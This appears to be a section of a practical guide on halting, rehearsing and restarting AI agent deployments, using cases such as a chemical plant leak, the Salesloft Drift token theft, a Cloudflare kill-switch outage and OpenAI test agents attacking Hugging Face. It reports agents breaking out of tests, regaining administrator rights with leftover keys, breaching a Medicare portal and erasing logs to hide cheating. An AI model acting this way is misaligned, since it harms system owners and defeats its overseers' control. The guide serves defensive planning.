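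- In the 17 hours before the accident, small leaks set off 32 gas alarms. Some staff put them down to the repair work.
- At 02:51 came the high-pressure alarms that staff blamed on condensed liquid. In fact the blockage had cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan was flowing into the waste-gas pipe. Two workers went separately to the building, probably to drain the pipe.
- Between 03:01 and 03:13, a worker, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves. The chemical escaped, turned to vapour and killed the supervisor.
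- Between 03:24 and 03:26, three gas detectors in the building set off alarms in the control room. The operator there acknowledged them but was concentrating on the pressure, and later didn't remember them.
- At about 03:30 the second worker called for help by radio. The first three colleagues to respond entered without breathing equipment. The second worker and two rescuers died.
- At 06:02 staff switched off the pump that was feeding the leak, which greatly slowed it. They closed the tank's emergency valve at 10:07.

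The plant had two ways to stop the flow, but the control room took about 40 minutes to recognise the scale of the emergency, and nobody switched off the pump for about three hours. Data showing the falling level in the storage tank might have revealed the source much sooner.

Real gas leaks set off the 32 earlier alarms. But the alarms sounded roughly every half hour and nobody had died, so staff learned to treat them as routine. The repair work made a large release more likely, but it also gave staff a harmless explanation for each alarm. Pressure and gas alarms together were much stronger evidence than either alone, but staff did not connect them.

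The alarm system made this worse. It sounded only at 25 parts per million, above the legal exposure limit of 10, and the building had no warning lights or sirens inside.

A firm that runs agents could make the same mistake while moving its supplier records to new software. The monitor would report dozens of changed bank details, and staff would mute it because they expected changes that week. A fraudster's change would look like all the others. Before such work, the firm should arrange a second signal that the work won't disturb, such as a phone call to any supplier whose account changes shortly before a large payment.

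A written instruction may not be enough either. DuPont's manual required staff to tell a supervisor and sound a plantwide alarm whenever a methyl mercaptan alarm went off. Perez cites a similar failure in aviation, where pilots whose approach becomes unstable are supposed to abandon the landing and try again, but only about 3% do. A trigger works better if the first response is automatic and causes little disruption. At the payments firm, a single alarm could hold the risky payments without anyone's approval, and a named person would then decide whether to release them or stop everything.

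### What the written analysis should contain

The firm should write its analysis for each deployment before an emergency and keep it short enough to use during one. The example below is for the payments agent, which runs 10,000 times a year.

| Entry | Payments agent |
|---|---|
| Harm a stop would avert, and how fast it grows | $5 million, at about $10,000 a minute |
| Who bears the harm | The firm and its customers, with an estimate for each |
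| Available stops | Hold payments to new or changed accounts; stop all payments |
| Chance that each works, with the date of the last test | Hold 70%; full stop 90% |
| Cost of each, including outsiders' losses | Hold $10,000; full stop $150,000, assuming suppliers are paid within a day |
| Expected harm from stopping | None found; the bank confirmed this |
| Thresholds | Hold at 0.29%; full stop at 14% |
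| Trigger | One detector for the hold; both, or confirmation by phone, for the full stop |
| Expected false stops | About two holds a week; one full stop a year |
| Highest acceptable rate of false stops | Three holds a week; two full stops a year |
| Time allowed for a check | 30 minutes; if nobody answers, keep the hold |
| Harms the firm won't trade against revenue | Losing the money for staff wages |
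| Who decides | The finance manager or a named deputy |
| Assumption most likely to change the answer | That the two detectors make independent errors |

Each figure needs a source, even if the source is only "the finance manager's guess", so that the person who orders the stop can see which numbers come from a test and which deserve less trust.

The firm should repeat the calculation when it raises the agent's spending limit, connects a new system or changes a detector. It should also compare the expected number of false stops with its records every few months. If it expected two holds a week and staff see ten, either the detector has become less reliable or something is wrong with the payments, and the firm should find out which before changing the threshold.

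## Carrying out a stop, rehearsing it and restarting

When the person with stop authority orders a stop, several people usually have to act, some of them in other organisations. They should normally take the steps in this order:

1. Halt the agent.
2. Revoke its access.
3. Warn the owners of the systems it has used.
4. Cancel or hold its queued work.
5. Confirm the halt from the outside systems' own records.
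6. Preserve the evidence.
7. Move to the fallback.

The deployer can usually take the first two steps alone and within minutes, and these steps keep the agent from adding to the damage while others respond. The order is only a default. Two people can work on different steps at once, and anything causing harm every minute should be dealt with first. The wholesaler, for example, should close its public folder before it deals with a payment that isn't due until Friday.

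### Halting the agent and revoking its access

An agent that is still running can create new work faster than people can cancel the old. If it runs on a rented machine, pausing the machine may be better than ending the program, because many cloud providers offer a pause that saves the machine's memory, including task numbers that somebody may need later. The firm may have to switch this feature on beforehand.

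In a few cases something else has to happen before the halt:

- If an outside program starts a task when the agent falls silent, somebody has to disable that task.
- If the agent supplies something another system needs, such as a daily payment into a prepaid account, a person has to take over the supply.
- If half-finished work would do more harm than finished work, as with the 2,000 price changes, a conventional program should complete or reverse it.

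The inventory should name these cases. If it names none, staff should halt the agent at once, without first looking for exceptions.

A stop has to reach every copy of a model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. They then found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

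After pausing the machine, the administrator should immediately revoke the agent's credential, because the machine can start again and a forgotten copy may still be running. If the credential is the only way to see the agent's open tasks, the administrator should save the list before revoking it, provided this takes only seconds.

Revoking the agent's known credentials isn't enough if it can make new ones. OpenAI's staff revoked agents' credentials on 5 July after finding that the agents had taken over an internal service. Two weeks later, agents in another test found key material left over from earlier activity and used it to give themselves administrator rights again. At the wholesaler, the administrator should look for keys and accounts that the agent created in the cloud.

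### What the Salesloft Drift revocations cost

Revoking many credentials at once is fast, but it also cuts off people who had nothing to do with the danger. Many companies had connected Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to the customer records they kept with Salesforce. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those records. Google's security researchers dated the thefts to 8–18 August and counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

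On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce. This shut the thieves out without hundreds of firms having to act. It also disconnected legitimate users, whose administrators had to reconnect Drift.

The first revocation was too narrow. On 28 August, Google warned that the thieves had also obtained tokens for other Drift connections, including some for email, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesforce then switched off its connections to all of Salesloft's products. It restored all of them except the Drift connection on 7 September. Sales staff who relied on the link between the two companies' software had to work without it for about ten days.

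Revoking access also could not bring back the copied data. The thieves had searched it for passwords and access keys to other services, so customers had to replace those as well. An agent's deployer should likewise replace any passwords in files the agent could read. The deployer should also expect that another company may cut the agent's connection without asking, for reasons unrelated to the agent.

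### Warning the owners and clearing the queue

The owners of the affected systems can see records that the deployer can't, and they may hold the only effective stop. In that case the warning comes first. The message can be short, but it should include:

- which account the agent used, and when
- what it did, as far as anyone knows
- what the deployer has already stopped
- what the owner should check or switch off
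- a phone number that somebody will answer.

The deployer should send this before it finishes investigating and mark any uncertain points. It should also ask the owner to keep its logs, since many services delete theirs after a set period. The wholesaler should phone, because an email containing the word "invoice" might go to the stranger whose address the agent mistyped.

Staff should deal with queued work next, starting with whatever is doing harm now and then taking the rest in order of cancellation deadline. That deadline may be well before the work is due, as with the wholesaler's payment. It is better to hold doubtful items than to delete them, because most of the queue is probably genuine, and deleting a payment to an honest supplier creates more work later.

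### Confirming the halt and keeping the evidence

The agent's own log shows only what the agent requested, so the deployer needs to confirm the stop with each outside system. The system should refuse a test request sent with the agent's credential, and its list of pending work should contain nothing unexplained. Staff may have to wait for the refusal for as long as the measured stop latency listed in the inventory.

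If a system provides neither, the deployer should assume that the agent's work there is still running. Perez describes a similar rule on the Metropolitan Railway in 1898. A driver who ran over a warning charge on the rails had to stop and then proceed cautiously, and if he saw no further signal, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

Preserving evidence normally waits until the harm is under control, but the earlier steps would destroy some of it. Before deleting the forwarding rule, for instance, the administrator should take a minute to copy both the rule and the folder's access log. The rule contains the mistyped address and so identifies the mailbox that received the invoices, and the log may show who downloaded what.

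The evidence should come from places the agent could not write to. OpenAI found that models in its tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating. On 5 July, OpenAI staff stopped the activity by taking the compromised service offline and preserved the record of it by keeping the service's storage.

The fallback comes last because it can collide with work that is still in the queue. For example, clerks might pay wages that the bank is also about to pay. If a service must not lapse, the fallback has to start first, and somebody has to accept the risk of duplicates. In either case, the fallback must not rely on the credentials or the mailbox that the firm has just shut down.

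With two people and a good inventory, the wholesaler's stop might go like this.

| Time | Office manager | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| 11:20 | Orders the stop and starts a written record | Pauses the agent's machine |
| 11:21 | Phones the bank to hold the £18,000 payment | Closes the public folder and ends the copying job |
| 11:25 | Phones the supplier on the number from an old invoice | Disables the agent's accounts and revokes its tokens |
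| 11:30 | Asks the bank for a list of all pending payments | Copies the forwarding rule, then deletes it |
| 11:45 | Marks the payments that the agent scheduled | Looks for other rules, jobs and keys that the agent created |
| 13:00 | Lets the clerks start paying by hand | Checks that each service refuses the agent's old token |

The administrator revokes access five minutes after the pause, because the folder is causing harm in the meantime and the known copy of the agent has already stopped. A third person could revoke access straight away.

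### How Hugging Face and OpenAI responded

In the July 2026 incident, two companies carried out these steps separately, and neither knew at first that both were dealing with the same event. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's report give the following sequence.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to a test run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
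| 5 July | | Takes the compromised internal service offline, keeps its storage and revokes agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | | Agents in the tests reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of its production systems | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | Publishes its account, with the source still unknown | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
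| 19 July | | Receives a new alert, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found | Finds the link, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests |

Hugging Face closed the way in, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It controlled all of these, so it did not need to know whose agents were attacking. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it.

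But this protected only Hugging Face. The test runs continued at OpenAI for another week, and on 19 July agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research systems. An owner's stop and a deployer's stop cover different things, and an owner can't request a deployer's stop without knowing who the deployer is.

OpenAI could have stopped the test run on 27 June, when responders had already connected the suspicious activity to it, but the run continued until the internal service failed a week later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A written rule, such as one to halt any run that uses a system outside its task, might have helped because staff would not have had to judge the danger from the first alert.

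The companies found the link by comparing records. OpenAI found credentials, which Hugging Face had already replaced, in files preserved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face had found the same account and one of OpenAI's internal addresses in its own investigation.

Hugging Face also needed a fallback for the investigation. It wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial services it tried first blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials were sent outside the company. An article for the security training organisation SANS, by a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, recommends testing such a model beforehand and not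 relying on a supplier to grant an exception during an emergency.

According to the same article, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover test code looked just like real malware. If a small firm can't tell within a day or two which of an agent's changes are harmless, restoring a known good version is probably less work than examining each change.

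### Telling Australia after 84 days

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the access controls of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The agency did not know until OpenAI told it on 10 September, almost three months after the incident.

*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Somebody read it on 11 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

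The harm appears to have been small. The portal holds aggregated statistics, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes OpenAI as finding no evidence that the agent reached patient records. But authorities say the agent also wrote files onto an internal server, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* (Asianet Newsable). Halting the agent would not have removed those files, and the agency could not look for them without knowing they existed.

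The delay had several causes. The government's systems failed to detect the access, which accounts for much of the first two months. OpenAI then spent nearly four weeks investigating because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account. It has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency did not contact the company until twelve days after the email arrived.

OpenAI was quicker to tell Hugging Face, which it did on the day it found the link. The two cases are not fully comparable, because Hugging Face had announced its break-in and had a team working on it, while nobody at Services Australia was expecting a call. A deployer can make up for some of that difference by recording an emergency contact for each system in the inventory and phoning until a person acknowledges the warning. An owner can help by publishing such a contact and having staff monitor it on weekends.

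### When a kill switch causes the outage

A stop can also cause damage. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, the company was increasing the amount of data its filters could examine, to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. Staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the increase. They did not need the tool at the time, so they switched it off.

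Cloudflare used a kill switch designed to disable a malfunctioning filter rule quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had used the switch in earlier incidents and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules and collects the results. The switch correctly skipped the second set. The software then tried to read results that did not exist, and visitors to the affected websites got an error message.

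The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts fired at 08:50, staff reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic recovered a minute later. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carries. The mistake in the code had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare's newer software, written in a programming language that guards against this kind of error, kept working.

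A stop that works on one kind of target can fail on another. A firm that has practised revoking an employee-style account can't assume the same command will work on a managed identity, so it should test each type of identity its agents use.

The speed that makes a kill switch useful also spread the error. Cloudflare was rolling out the larger filters gradually, but the switch used a system that sends a change to every server within seconds. Turning off the testing tool wasn't urgent, so a delay to try the switch on a few servers first would have done little harm. A firm with ten agents can also stop them in stages when harm is slow or only suspected, by revoking one agent's access, checking the outside systems for a few minutes, and then revoking the rest. When money is leaving the account, the firm should stop all ten at once.

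The reversal came 21 minutes after the first alerts, and that interval made up most of the outage. A plan should include a way to undo each stop that does not depend on anything the stop has switched off. After a longer outage on 18 November, Cloudflare had begun making such changes safer, but it hadn't finished. On 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) set out a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work.

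The outage is weak evidence against kill switches, since the same kill switch had helped in earlier incidents. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary by a self-described fan of kill switches, points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. A planner should therefore choose a few simple stops that staff test often over many untested ones.

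### Rehearsing the whole procedure

Testing a single stop measures how long one system takes to block the agent. A rehearsal covers everything from the first report to the fallback, and it tends to expose problems in the human steps, such as a phone number that nobody answers at night, a deputy whose account has expired, or an instruction that refers to a menu the supplier has since moved. People lose attention when they supervise a process that rarely needs them, as Perez notes, so even a well-trained supervisor needs practice.

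Two escalator accidents at Davis station near Boston suggest that reminders might get people to use an emergency stop sooner. In February 2026, two riders pulled briefly at a trapped man and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Only a transit worker used the stop button. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders to press it. In July the same escalator trapped a woman, and somebody used the stop within about two minutes.

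Two accidents can't show that the campaign worked, though a slow response followed by a quick one is what one would hope to see if it did. If the campaign had no effect and riders stop the escalator quickly in half of all such accidents, that sequence would still happen 25% of the time. If they stop it quickly in anywhere from 12% to 88% of accidents, the chance is at least 10%.

There are other explanations too. The first accident happened shortly before five in the morning. The death was in the news, so riders may have known about the button without the campaign. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Conflicts differ from escalator accidents, but the study suggests that February's response may have been unusually poor. If so, the next response would probably have been better even without the campaign.

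A reminder takes so little effort that the weak evidence is still enough to justify one. The main drawback is that people might misuse the stop. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. A firm can still publicise its mildest stop to everyone. At the payments firm, any clerk could hold payments to new accounts, but only the finance manager or a deputy could stop all payments.

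A firm's own rehearsals can also be hard to compare. If the first takes 40 minutes and the second 15, the staff may have improved, or the second scenario may have been easier. Timing each step over several rehearsals gives better evidence of whether staff have improved, and shows which step is slow.

A first rehearsal can be an hour's conversation around a table, in which somebody describes an emergency and each person explains what they would do. Later ones should use a real agent with harmless tasks and include complications:

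- The finance manager is on a flight.
- The bank's emergency line doesn't answer.
- The agent's dashboard shows that it has stopped, but a sub-agent is still sending requests.
- The AI tool that staff normally use to read logs refuses to help.
- The first report arrives on a Saturday night.

The last of these is realistic, because the intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week.

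### Restarting on evidence

Aviation regulators ground aircraft on preliminary evidence but require proof of a fix before letting them fly again. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA's order set no date for the planes' return.

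The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, twenty months later. The fault involved the design of a flight-control system and how it worked with a sensor and the pilots, so the return required new software, new training and a fresh review. Each plane still had to receive the required corrections before its next flight. In 2013, after battery fires and failures on the Boeing 787, the FAA had similarly required airlines to modify the battery system before the planes could fly again. Perez points out that neither return had to wait for the accident investigation to end.

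OpenAI's restart in July went badly. After the shutdown on 5 July, staff removed a shared credential, blocked the weak points they had found and limited what agents could request. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown weakness. The people in charge of the response had not realised that the agents were communicating with one another, so their fixes did not address the behaviour that led the agents to look for routes to the internet.

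The company was stricter after 20 July. It reviews each type of work separately before allowing it again, and requires restrictions on the network, monitoring and the agents' instructions. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not resume automatically.

The wholesaler could use these conditions:

- Staff understand what went wrong well enough to name the change that prevents it.
- Somebody other than the person who made the change has tested it.
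- The outside systems contain nothing unexplained that the agent left behind.
- The agent has new credentials with no more access than its work requires, and the old ones stay revoked.
- Staff have corrected anything that failed during the stop itself.
- The person with stop authority has approved the restart in writing.

The amount of testing needed to show that a correction works depends on the type of correction. Suppose the agent accepts false bank details from one deceptive email in 200, and the firm changes its instructions. If the change did nothing, the agent would still pass 200 test emails in a row 37% of the time. It would pass 600 in a row about 5% of the time, so the firm needs at least 600 test emails. A rule in the gateway that blocks every change of bank details until a clerk has phoned the supplier is much easier to verify, because a conventional program applies the same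 rule each time. The firm should prefer that kind of correction where possible.

The restart can happen in stages, as Anthropic's did in June. The wholesaler might first let the agent draft payments for a clerk to send, then let it pay existing suppliers up to £500, and finally restore its normal limits. The agent should move to the next stage after a set number of correct payments, since a week with few payments gives little evidence that it is working correctly.

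Before the first live payment, the clerks should compare the agent's held queue with the payments they have made by hand, or the restart will pay some suppliers twice. They should then release the remaining payments in batches, so that a mistake affects ten payments rather than three hundred.

Managers will want a date to give customers, and an estimate is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as a deadline. A deadline encourages staff to declare the correction finished when the day arrives, and it leads the firm to plan too short a fallback. Two clerks with a printed list can manage for a few days, but if the correction takes two months, the firm will need to hire help or sign up for a simpler payment service that doesn't use an agent.
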